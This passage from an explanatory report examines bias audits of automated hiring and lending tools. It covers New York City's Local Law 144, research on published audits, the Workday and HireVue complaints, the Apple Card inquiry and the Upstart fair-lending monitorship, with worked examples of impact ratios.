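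In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups filed a complaint, centred on disability, with the EEOC and Colorado's civil rights agency. According to ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman, had worked for the software company Intuit for five tax seasons, with bonuses and praise for her communication. When she applied for promotion in 2024, Intuit required a HireVue video interview. She asked for a human captioner, but Intuit refused and told her that HireVue's software had subtitles. According to New England Biz Law Update's (2025) summary of the complaint, none appeared, so she relied on her browser's automatic captions. She did not get the job, and the feedback advised her to "practice active listening".

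The complaint also alleges that HireVue's speech recognition was likely to mistranscribe her answers and so lower her score. It cites a study in which several such systems got half the words wrong, on average, for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. The study is not direct evidence about HireVue's software. Fisher Phillips' *AI Screening Systems Face Fresh Scrutiny* reports that both companies deny the allegations and that HireVue says Intuit did not use an AI assessment in this interview. If that is true, the claim about scoring fails, but the claim about captions is unaffected. Neither agency appears to have published a decision, but the EEOC must keep such charges confidential, so there may be an outcome that was not announced.

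ORCAA's 2020 report had touched on both issues. It listed a study of accents and transcription as "in progress", and a plan to tell candidates whom to contact about accommodations. The complaint doesn't show that ORCAA's findings were wrong, since it concerns a different use of the product four years later. But an impact ratio covers only people who complete the assessment, and could not have revealed that a deaf applicant was unable to follow the questions.

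*Mobley v. Workday* could affect many more applicants. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026). In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that a vendor can be liable as an agent of the employers that use its software. In May 2025 she let other rejected applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim.

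Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported the judge's ruling of 22 June 2026. She allowed claims under California law to proceed, even for applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also let the federal disability claim proceed. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it. The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminated, and the plaintiffs' other allegations, of discrimination against Black applicants, women and people over 40, remain in dispute.

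Workday calls the claims false. It says its tools do not make hiring decisions, that it tests them rigorously, and that they consider "only job qualifications, not protected traits". The Northeastern auditors checked a similar statement when they confirmed that pymetrics's models did not use sex or race as inputs. Such a check would not settle the disability claim, which is that Workday's software penalises indirect signs of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment. To test that, an auditor would need to know which applicants were disabled, and employers often don't have that information.

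## New York City's law requiring bias audits of hiring tools

HireVue and pymetrics chose to be audited, but since July 2023, New York City has required employers to have certain hiring software audited. Local Law 144, which the city enacted in 2021, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and enforces them.

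### Which tools count and who must arrange the audit

Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a covered tool produces a prediction or classification, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation to interview someone. A computer must also have at least partly determined which of the tool's inputs matter and how much. Software that only transcribes an interview or converts a document isn't covered.

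The law also covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of human staff. Suppose two companies buy the same software, which scores applicants from 0 to 100. One interviews everyone who scores above 70, so it needs an audit. The other gives the score a weight of 30%, and gives 35% each to experience and a recruiter's opinion. This second company needs no audit, although a low score could still keep many applicants from getting an interview.

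The law applies to early screening as well as final decisions. But DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that employers need no audit for software that searches a bank of CVs or invites people to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job. The law also covers only jobs linked to an office in the city.

The employer is responsible for the audit, even though most employers lease their tools from vendors. A vendor may hire an auditor and share the results with its customers. The auditor must not have been involved in developing, distributing or using the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The employer or vendor may still choose the auditor and pay the fee. DCWP does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

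### What auditors calculate and employers publish

For a tool that selects applicants or sorts them into classes, the auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, so that Black women, for example, appear as a separate group. The Northeastern audit of pymetrics left out these combined groups.

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants. Each group's scoring rate is the share of its members who score above that median. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest group's rate. The auditor must also report how many people the calculations leave out because their sex or race is unknown. If a group makes up less than 2% of the data, the auditor may omit its impact ratio but must explain why and still report the group's size and scoring rate.

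DCWP's rule includes an example of a hypothetical tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Of the women, 44.7% score above the median, against 54.3% of the men, which gives an impact ratio of 0.82. The gap is much wider between some groups defined by both sex and race or ethnicity. Three of 12 Asian women score above the median, against 12 of 16 Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33. Rates for small groups can also be fragile. The example includes four Pacific Islander men, and if one of their scores had fallen on the other side of the median, the group's rate would have changed by 25 percentage points. These four men make up 2.4% of the sample, which is too large a share for the auditor to leave them out.

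On the employment section of its website, the employer must post the audit's date, the source of the data, the size of each group, the rates, the impact ratios, the number of unknowns and the date it began using the tool. It must keep this information online for six months after it last uses the tool. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, although a general notice on the website is enough. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the employer need not offer one.

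New York City's Local Law 144 sets a civil penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day an employer uses a tool in breach of the law is a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day for 365 days), but they note that the law is unclear on whether to count violations by tool, applicant or job posting.

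The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so a tool with a ratio of 0.33 complies as fully as one with a ratio of 1.0, provided that the employer publishes the figure. According to DCWP's guidance, the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". Federal, state and city discrimination laws still apply, but DCWP refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

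### Why a missing audit does not prove a breach

Wright and colleagues tested compliance about five months after enforcement began. They asked 155 students to act as job seekers and look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

The study does not show that 95% of employers broke the law, because some employers with no published audit may have had no duty to publish one. They might not use a covered tool, or might have decided that their tool falls outside the definition. Others may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor while they use the tool, or may have completed an audit and kept it private, all of which would be breaches if the tool is covered. Employers can also lawfully send notices by post or email, where the students would not see them, and some may have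 put documents on pages that the students failed to find.

Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that have complied but not those that haven't, because only the employer knows which tools it uses and how much weight it gives them. Applicants can't see this either, and the law gives them no right to sue over a missing audit.

Employers also have a reason not to publish their audit results. A published impact ratio below 0.8 may attract a discrimination lawsuit, which could cost far more than the city's penalties, and no federal agency has promised to spare employers that publish unfavourable results. The companies with the worst ratios therefore have the most to gain by deciding that the law does not cover them. This may be why about 96% of the impact ratios the students found were above 0.8. Another possible reason is that vendors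 design their tools to meet the four-fifths rule, as pymetrics did. It is not possible to tell from the published audits which explanation matters more.

Some other employers stopped using the tools even though the city was not enforcing the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). It is unclear whether applicants benefited, since no law requires employers to publish similar figures for human recruiters.

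### What 116 audits contained

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the audits themselves. The city has no public collection of audits, so the researchers spent hundreds of hours over about 18 months looking for them. They searched careers pages, job advertisements, privacy policies and auditors' websites, and compared their list with those of other researchers.

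Some audits disappeared during the search. Employers and auditors often posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results, so the team began saving permanent copies. The team dropped one report because it disappeared before they could check their data against it.

The 44 reports collected by early November 2024 contained 116 audits of particular tools and positions. They came from 31 organisations, including some vendors, and covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. An industry report had found that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies used applicant-tracking software. This software often includes automated screening, but the law does not cover all of it, so the two percentages cannot be used to calculate a rate of non-compliance.

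Of the 116 audits, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8, even though nearly all individual ratios were above 0.8. A full audit can report 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for combined groups), so a small share of low ratios spread across many audits is enough to affect half of them. Every ratio below 0.8 came from a comparison by race or by combined group, so an audit that compared only men and women would have found none.

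Under the rule, auditors divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of audits reported at least one that did. Their auditors had divided by another group's rate, often because they disagreed about which groups to include. The researchers could not find the date of first use in 86% of audits, although the law requires it. In 62% they could not tell which job the tool was for, but the law does not require employers to disclose that. They found 2024 follow-ups for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, though an employer that had stopped using a tool would not have needed a new audit.

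### Applicants of unknown sex or race

In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Leaving them out can hide a disparity. Suppose 1,000 people apply, half of them women, but only 600 disclose their sex. The auditor does not have the information in the second row of the table.

| Applicants | Men who pass | Women who pass | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
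|---|---|---|---|
| Sex disclosed | 150 of 300 (50%) | 135 of 300 (45%) | 0.90 |
| Sex not disclosed | 100 of 200 (50%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Everyone | 250 of 500 (50%) | 195 of 500 (39%) | 0.78 |

The employer would publish a ratio of 0.90, comfortably above the four-fifths threshold, while the true ratio is below it.

Gerchick and colleagues estimated how far missing data could change the published ratios. For each group, they assumed that every unknown applicant belonged to it, then calculated the selection rate if all of those applicants had failed and if all had passed. If *s* members of the group passed out of *n* who disclosed, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's selection rate must lie between *s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*). In the example, the rate for women lies between 135 ÷ 700, or 19%, and 535 ÷ 700, or 76%. If the men's rate stays at 50%, the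 impact ratio for women could be anywhere from 0.39 to 1.53.

If the unknown applicants all belonged to one group, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is extreme and will rarely hold. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. These percentages show that a ratio above 0.8 is weak reassurance when many applicants are missing from the calculation, but they are not estimates of how many tools actually fall short.

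Auditors can narrow the range by using the number of unknown applicants who passed, which the employer already has because the tool scored them too. In the example, 160 of the 400 unknown applicants passed, a rate of 40%, against 47.5% for those who disclosed their sex. The difference suggests that the two groups are not alike. Knowing how many passed also limits the possible ratio for women to between 0.50 and 1.28, if the men's rate again stays at 50%. Gerchick and colleagues want future laws to require both a separate result for people who did not disclose and a range around each ratio.

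The city's guidance forbids auditors from using software to infer people's sex or race, for example from their names. This prevents wrong guesses, but auditors must then rely on what applicants choose to disclose.

### Test data and the median score

If an employer has too few records for a statistically meaningful audit, the auditor may use test data, meaning any data that did not come from real use of the tool. DCWP set no standard for test data, saying it wanted to leave room for good practice to develop. It also let auditors decide when an employer has too few records.

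Auditors used test data in 16% of the 44 reports, and Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the type of data in another 9%. At least one auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores will usually be similar for men and women whatever the real tool does, so such an audit provides no evidence about the tool. In another audit, every group had the same selection rate in the test data.

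Audits that use real data can mislead too, because the scoring rate measures only the share of each group that scores above the median. If 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of them are men and five are women, the selection rates are 15% and 5%, and the impact ratio for women is 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33. The audit would correctly report 1.0 but would not show this disparity.

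A gap at the median can also exaggerate the disparity in who advances, for example when an employer uses scores only to reject the lowest 5%. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring gaps across the whole range of scores, especially at the thresholds employers use. An auditor could focus on those thresholds only if employers disclosed them, and employers using the same tool might not share a single threshold.

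### Pooled data from many employers

The law lets an auditor combine records from several employers that use the same tool. An employer may then rely on the combined audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. There is no minimum contribution, and the employers need not have been hiring for similar jobs. The danger is that opposite disparities cancel out:

| Employer | Men who pass | Women who pass | Lowest impact ratio |
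|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67, for women |
| B | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67, for men |
| A and B pooled | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

Both employers could publish the pooled figure, even though each has a ratio well below 0.8. Readers of the actual audits often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted them. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on HireVue tools appeared to include results from the same analysis. That would be lawful if the data were pooled, but JetBlue applicants could not learn from such a report how the tool had treated JetBlue's applicants.

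Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* that pooling also hides disparities in practice. They obtained pymetrics' records of about 4.2 million applications made between December 2018 and December 2022 to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could not edit or veto the research. Across all positions, its software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

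The researchers then examined each position separately, as US guidelines on employee selection require. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. By that standard, 10.6% of the positions they could test had an adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.3% on Asian applicants. The positions with an adverse impact on Black applicants received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. If Black applicants for those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward.

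The Northeastern audit had checked how pymetrics tested its models before release. Bommasani and colleagues' results suggest that passing that test did not reliably prevent disparities among real applicants.

This evidence has limits. About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, and many lived outside the United States, where the four-fifths rule does not apply. The data come from one vendor with an unusual, game-based method. The researchers also could not tell whether a less discriminatory alternative existed.

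The study also shows why a regulator might permit pooling. The researchers excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants disclosed their race, and could test for adverse impact on Black applicants at only 772 of the 1,746 positions. A small employer that hires for a few jobs a year may never have enough applicants for a useful audit. A sensible compromise would be to report pooled results along with separate results for each position or employer with enough data. Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring each position separately, and note that the worked example in the city's rule appears to pool all the data.

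### The same applicants rejected everywhere

Impact ratios compare groups, so they cannot show whether one vendor's software keeps rejecting the same individuals. Bommasani and colleagues also investigated this question, and they use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many employers' reliance on the same or similar algorithms. The vendor pymetrics kept applicants' game results for 330 days and reused them for their other applications, and 42 of its models served positions at more than one company.

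Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them. The researchers estimated how common rejection from every position would be if each decision were independent, by calculating how often randomly chosen applicants, one for each position, would all be rejected. Actual applicants were rejected from every position more often than this baseline, however many positions they applied to.

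Bommasani and colleagues then looked at an earlier experiment in which economists had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The rate of total rejection in that experiment closely matched the baseline. They think this suggests that the excess in the pymetrics data may be a feature of centralised screening. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists designed their invented applicants to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Weaker applicants would be rejected more often than the baseline predicts even if the employers had nothing in common.

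The researchers simulated how many applications a person would need to avoid being rejected everywhere. They had 495 pymetrics models assess 939 real applicants, and each applicant passed at least 52. But people don't apply for every job, so the researchers limited each person to positions connected to their real applications through other applicants who had applied to both. Under that limit, a person needed 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough.

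### Vendors, employers and the parts between them

New York City's law places every duty on the employer, but the vendor usually controls the model and the information about how it works. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) that this split can leave nobody able to audit the whole system. They point out that a vendor may cite trade secrets and decline to take part in an audit, while the employer remains liable.

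Hiring software often has several parts from different suppliers. One program extracts information from CVs, another ranks the applicants, and the employer sets the score needed for an interview. Each part may seem unbiased alone but contribute to discrimination when combined with the others. For example, the first program might miss some qualifications earned abroad. This would do little harm if the employer interviewed most applicants, but could exclude nearly all immigrants if it interviewed only the top few. The program's supplier does not know what score the employer requires, and the employer cannot tell which qualifications were missed. Even after an auditor finds a disparity, the company that must answer for it may be unable to change the part that caused it.

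Sharma and Molamohammadi reached these conclusions by reviewing research and regulations, and did not measure how often such failures occur. But other evidence supports their point about access. Gerchick and colleagues cite interviews in which auditors working under the New York law described serious difficulty getting the data they needed.

They propose auditing the combined system before an employer starts using it and again after major updates. Vendors would disclose which definition of fairness they designed for, and contracts would specify who must fix a problem and by when. Employers and vendors would also log the software version and threshold used for each decision. They recommend audits at least every quarter, because a vendor can change its model the day after an annual audit. That would be expensive for small employers, and quarterly samples would often be too small to reveal much.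 A log would be cheaper, and without one an auditor may be unable to reconstruct what happened.

### The State Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

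DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's telephone line for public services, with questions about hiring tools, operators misrouted 75% of the calls, which never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Even if 311 had routed every call correctly, applicants could complain only if they knew that an employer had used a covered tool, and the students had found few employers that posted the required notice.

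DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations, which concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The potential violations have not been tested in a hearing, but the gap is too wide to be explained by a few disputed judgments.

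Researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled lists of employers with published audits, and DCWP took the 32 companies it reviewed from those lists. The review therefore covered companies that had at least tried to comply and left out those that had published nothing. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's office found that DCWP could investigate without a complaint and rarely did.

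DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to depend on complaints. The first claim is unconvincing because the agency had few ways to find such evidence. DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, track annual audits, consult the technology office, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it resisted proposals to study why complaints were so rare, look for unreported violations, and fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement. DCI also produced the HireVue reports with apparently duplicated results.

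DCWP has become more assertive since then. In November 2026 another law firm, WilmerHale, told clients in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) to expect more aggressive enforcement under Commissioner Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission, and noted that the agency had more money and staff. It is not clear that this effort has reached hiring tools, since DCWP does not appear to have announced a fine under Local Law 144 in 2026 or changed its 2023 rule. The city did enact Local Law 25 of 2026, which orders research into how algorithmic tools affect employees (New York City Council, *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report*, 2026).

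### The law as a first step, and proposals to repair it

Supporters can fairly say that New York acted when almost nobody else had. *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), from the office of the New York City Public Advocate, the city's elected watchdog, describes the law as an example of local government acting in the absence of broad national legislation. Wright and colleagues criticize the law but call it promising, and say it has created a market for auditors and a place to experiment with methods.

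The law has also produced new evidence. Many of the disparities that Gerchick and colleagues found were in the results for combined groups, which the law requires. They could calculate the effect of missing data only because the final rule made auditors publish the number of applicants whose demographic data was unknown, a requirement that DCWP added after public comments. Before the law, a vendor could keep all these figures private.

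The case that the law helps applicants is weaker. Its drafters expected people to use the audits to avoid biased employers, which would give employers a reason to choose fairer tools. To avoid an employer this way, an applicant must find the audit, understand a table of impact ratios, and be willing to give up a possible job. Wright and colleagues conclude that the available information is not enough to tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it, or made it harder to observe.

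Several of Gerchick and colleagues' ten recommendations would cost little. Employers would send each audit to the regulator, which would keep a public collection, and old audits would stay online. Each audit would use a standard machine-readable format and state the tool's version and the period the data cover. These changes would have saved the researchers most of their search and stopped employers from overwriting unfavourable results.

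The researchers' other proposals are more demanding. They want auditors to have greater access to the tools and to examine more kinds of discrimination, including by age, disability and pregnancy. Employers often lack the data to do this, as the disability claims against HireVue and Workday showed. The researchers also want published criteria for an auditor's overall conclusion. One auditor declared that tools "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it failed a tool. Clear criteria would make such verdicts harder to justify, but a fixed pass mark could encourage auditors to choose whichever data or threshold gave the desired result.

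A proposal to make employers register a compliant audit before they start using a tool would affect enforcement most directly. The regulator would then know who had complied without searching hundreds of websites. Under New York's current definition, however, an employer could still avoid registering by deciding that a recruiter's opinion counts for slightly more than the software's score. To prevent that, the city would have to cover any tool that scores or screens applicants, whatever weight the employer claims to give it.

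## Apple Card and Upstart: two examinations of lending decisions

Employers and vendors control most of what outsiders can learn from New York City's hiring audits, but in two American credit cases, outside examiners obtained records of individual applicants. New York's financial regulator used its legal powers to examine the Apple Card and found no unlawful discrimination against women. The lending company Upstart agreed to let a law firm test its model, and the firm found that it approved Black applicants at less than 90% of the rate for white applicants. The two examiners measured disparities differently, which may partly explain why their findings differed.

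Both cases fell under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which Congress passed in 1974 to protect women and extended in 1976 to race and other traits. Examiners looked for disparate treatment, which means basing a lending decision on a protected trait or a close stand-in for one. They also looked for disparate impact, which has the same meaning as in hiring and again depends partly on whether a less discriminatory alternative exists.

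### The Apple Card complaints

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019. Goldman set the credit policy and made the lending decisions, although advertisements described the card as "created by Apple, not a bank". On 7 November the software entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson began complaining on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's. The couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses generally own property in common. A customer service agent could not explain the difference. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, reported a similar gap between his limit and his wife's.

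Within days, Goldman reviewed both couples' files and raised the women's limits to match their husbands'. It also dropped a rule that made new cardholders wait six months before appealing.

The New York State Department of Financial Services opened an inquiry, described in its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). The department read several thousand pages of records, met both companies and interviewed applicants who had complained. It also obtained lending data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, from the card's launch to the first complaints. An outsider with only black-box access could not have assembled this dataset.

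The department checked for disparate treatment by searching for any policy that set lower limits for women or judged them by different standards, and found none. It also asked Goldman to justify its decision on each person who had complained to the department. The bank cited factors such as credit scores, debts, income and missed payments, and the department found these explanations consistent with the bank's written policy.

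The department checked for disparate impact using regression analysis, which estimates how one factor relates to an outcome while holding others constant. It concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes.

Many of the couples assumed that sharing their finances entitled them to the same terms. The department found that the spouses typically had different credit scores and histories. Sometimes only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had one. Apple Card also did not let a cardholder add a spouse as an authorised user, so each had to apply alone.

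The department was more critical of how Goldman and Apple had treated their customers. Federal law requires a lender to explain why it refused credit, but not why it set a particular limit. Goldman could explain its decisions when a regulator asked, but it had not explained them clearly to applicants. The department thought the bank had been unprepared for surprising results and under pressure to launch by a fixed date.

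The companies later published an account of the data they used to make their decisions. In June 2020 they also introduced a programme that gave some rejected applicants steps they could take to qualify. By the time of the report, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had been approved for a card. The programme did not help people who, like Hansson's wife, had a card but a low limit.

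### What the Apple Card inquiry left open

Comparing men and women with equivalent credit characteristics shows whether a lender treats them equally when their records are the same, but it can miss a disparity caused by the characteristics themselves. Suppose a lender approves 90% of applicants with a long credit history and 30% of those with a short one, men and women alike. If women are more likely to have short histories, the lender will approve a smaller share of women overall, and the comparison won't show it.

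| Credit history | Men approved | Women approved |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 72 of 80 (90%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Short | 6 of 20 (30%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |
| Everyone | 78 of 100 (78%) | 54 of 100 (54%) |

A regression that held credit history constant would show no difference between men and women, but the overall ratio is 54 ÷ 78, or 0.69. The gap may be lawful if length of history predicts repayment well. To find out, an examiner would have to check whether the lender needs to give length of history so much weight, and whether another model would predict repayment as well with a smaller gap.

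The department's report does not give overall approval rates or average credit limits for men and women, list the factors in the regression, or describe any search for a less discriminatory alternative. The inquiry is therefore good evidence that Goldman did not hold women to a different standard, but weaker evidence that its standards did not put them at an avoidable disadvantage. Outsiders cannot check either conclusion because the data remain confidential.

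The department also cautioned against reading its finding as proof that access to credit was equal. Most of the people who complained had good credit elsewhere, which was why the card's terms surprised them. The department warned that credit scores can perpetuate past discrimination. Payday lenders, for example, often leave repaid loans out of credit reports, but unpaid loans frequently appear. Customers with few other places to borrow can therefore damage their scores with these loans but seldom improve them.

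### Upstart and applicants' colleges

Upstart runs an online platform that assesses borrowers for banks and investors. It opened in 2014 with the stated aim of approving more people with short credit histories, partly by considering their education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published a study comparing otherwise similar applicants who had attended different colleges. The center concluded that Upstart charged applicants more if they had attended colleges that mainly serve Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed the study, and Democratic senators wrote to the company with concerns about its use of education data.

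The advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights law organisation, then negotiated with Upstart. Their agreement of 1 December 2020 required Upstart to contract with the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax as a neutral monitor (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020). The term was two years from the first periodic report. All three parties had agreed on the monitor, but it could only recommend changes, which Upstart was free to refuse.

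Upstart changed how it used education before any testing began. According to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the last of the monitor's four reports, the company had grouped colleges by the average admission test scores of their incoming students but switched to grouping them by their graduates' earnings. It also adjusted the earnings for colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial minority group, so that average earnings were the same for these colleges as for the others. If graduates of one such college earned 10% more than the average for its group, Upstart treated it like a college in the other group whose graduates earned 10% more than that group's average.

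These changes addressed the original complaint, but they also meant that the monitor, Relman Colfax, never tested the model the advocates had criticised. Relman Colfax took no position on the advocates' study. The monitor used a different method and had much better access, including data on Upstart's borrowers and the model's variables.

The firm first looked for proxies, variables that predict repayment only or mainly because they are correlated with a protected trait. Using one can amount to disparate treatment even if the model never uses race directly. Relman Colfax found no evidence that any single variable was a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age. Some variables did predict whether an applicant was 62 or older, as measures of time often do, and Upstart agreed to cap more of them. With a cap of 120 months, for example, a model treats an account open for 40 years like one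 open for ten.

This result applies only to variables considered individually. A machine-learning model can combine several harmless-looking inputs into a close proxy for race, and the monitor's method could not detect such combinations. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2021) acknowledged in a joint announcement with the other parties that the test could not rule out proxies.

### Estimating race from a name and an address

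Upstart did not know its applicants' race. Regulation B, the federal rule that implements ECOA, generally forbids lenders to ask about race or sex. The ban is meant to keep the answers out of lending decisions, but it also makes discrimination harder to find. Mortgage lenders are an exception because a separate law requires them to collect and report these data. Small-business lenders will face a similar requirement from 1 January 2028 under a revised rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending. No such requirement covers personal loans, car loans, credit cards or student loans.

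Examiners therefore estimate race, usually from a person's surname and address. The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, and the CFPB published an account of its own version in 2014. It starts with census figures on how people with a given surname describe their race, then adjusts them for where the person lives:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

The last term is the share of a racial group's national population that lives in that neighbourhood. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are white and 40% are Black, and the applicant's neighbourhood is home to one in 10,000 of the country's white people and four in 10,000 of its Black people. Multiplying the two shares for each group gives a white-to-Black ratio of 0.6 × 1 to 0.4 × 4, or 0.6 to 1.6. The chance that the applicant is Black is therefore 1.6 ÷ (0.6 + 1.6), or about 73%. An examiner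 can then label the applicant Black, or include the applicant in both groups' averages, with a weight of 0.73 in the Black average and 0.27 in the white average.

The method assumes that, within a racial group, surname has no bearing on where a person lives. It also works poorly for people whose surname is a poor indicator of their background, such as some who took a spouse's name. Relman Colfax did not report results for Native American or multiracial applicants because the estimates for them were too unreliable.

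Errors in labelling applicants' race can make a disparity look smaller than it is. Suppose a lender approves 50% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.88. If 20% of the people labelled Black are actually white, and 5% of those labelled white are actually Black, the measured approval rates will be about 49.7% for white applicants and 45.2% for Black applicants, a ratio of 0.91.

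Errors can also exaggerate a gap. The method is more likely to label Black people as white if they live in mostly white neighbourhoods. If these applicants also have stronger credit than other Black applicants, those still labelled Black will have a lower approval rate than Black applicants as a whole. Without a sample of people whose race is known, an examiner can't easily tell which error is larger.

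Hiring audits in New York City can use the demographic information that applicants disclose. Lenders could not ask Upstart's loan applicants for this information, so any test had to rely on estimates.

### The gaps in approvals and prices

Relman Colfax divided each group's approval rate by that of a comparison group, which for Black applicants was non-Hispanic white applicants. This approval ratio resembles the impact ratio in hiring, but the comparison group need not have the highest approval rate, so the ratio can exceed 1. The monitor considered a gap worth investigating if it was statistically significant and the ratio was below 0.90, a stricter threshold than the four-fifths rule.

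For prices, the monitor subtracted the comparison group's average interest rate from the other group's and divided the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely rates vary among all borrowers. If Black borrowers paid 22% on average, white borrowers paid 20.5% and the standard deviation was six percentage points, the result would be 1.5 ÷ 6, or 0.25, which is below the monitor's threshold of 0.30.

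Unlike New York's regulator, the monitor did not first hold creditworthiness constant. Its third report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), explains that a less discriminatory alternative may exist even when every factor in a model is legitimate. Under this approach, the lender in the example with long and short credit histories would have failed the first test, which would have triggered a search for an alternative.

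In data from early 2021, Black applicants and women had lower approval rates than their comparison groups, but the ratio was below 0.90 only for Black applicants. Hispanic and Asian applicants and people aged 62 or over had higher approval rates than their comparison groups. By early 2022, the approval rate for Hispanic applicants was also lower than their comparison group's, though the ratio was not below 0.90. The ratio for Black applicants was still below 0.90.

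The monitor found some small price disparities for Black, Hispanic and female borrowers, none above 0.30. The parties' joint announcement, the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024), simplified this to a statement that the monitor "did not find pricing disparities".

The public reports omit the ratios to protect Upstart's commercial information. Readers know that the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, but not whether it was 0.89 or 0.60, which would be a far more serious disparity. Upstart responded that the gap was an industry-wide problem rooted in decades of racial inequity, according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. That may well be true, and Relman Colfax said it often found at least one such gap in other lenders' models. A common gap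 can still be avoidable, and the monitor next tested whether Upstart's was.

### The search for a less discriminatory model

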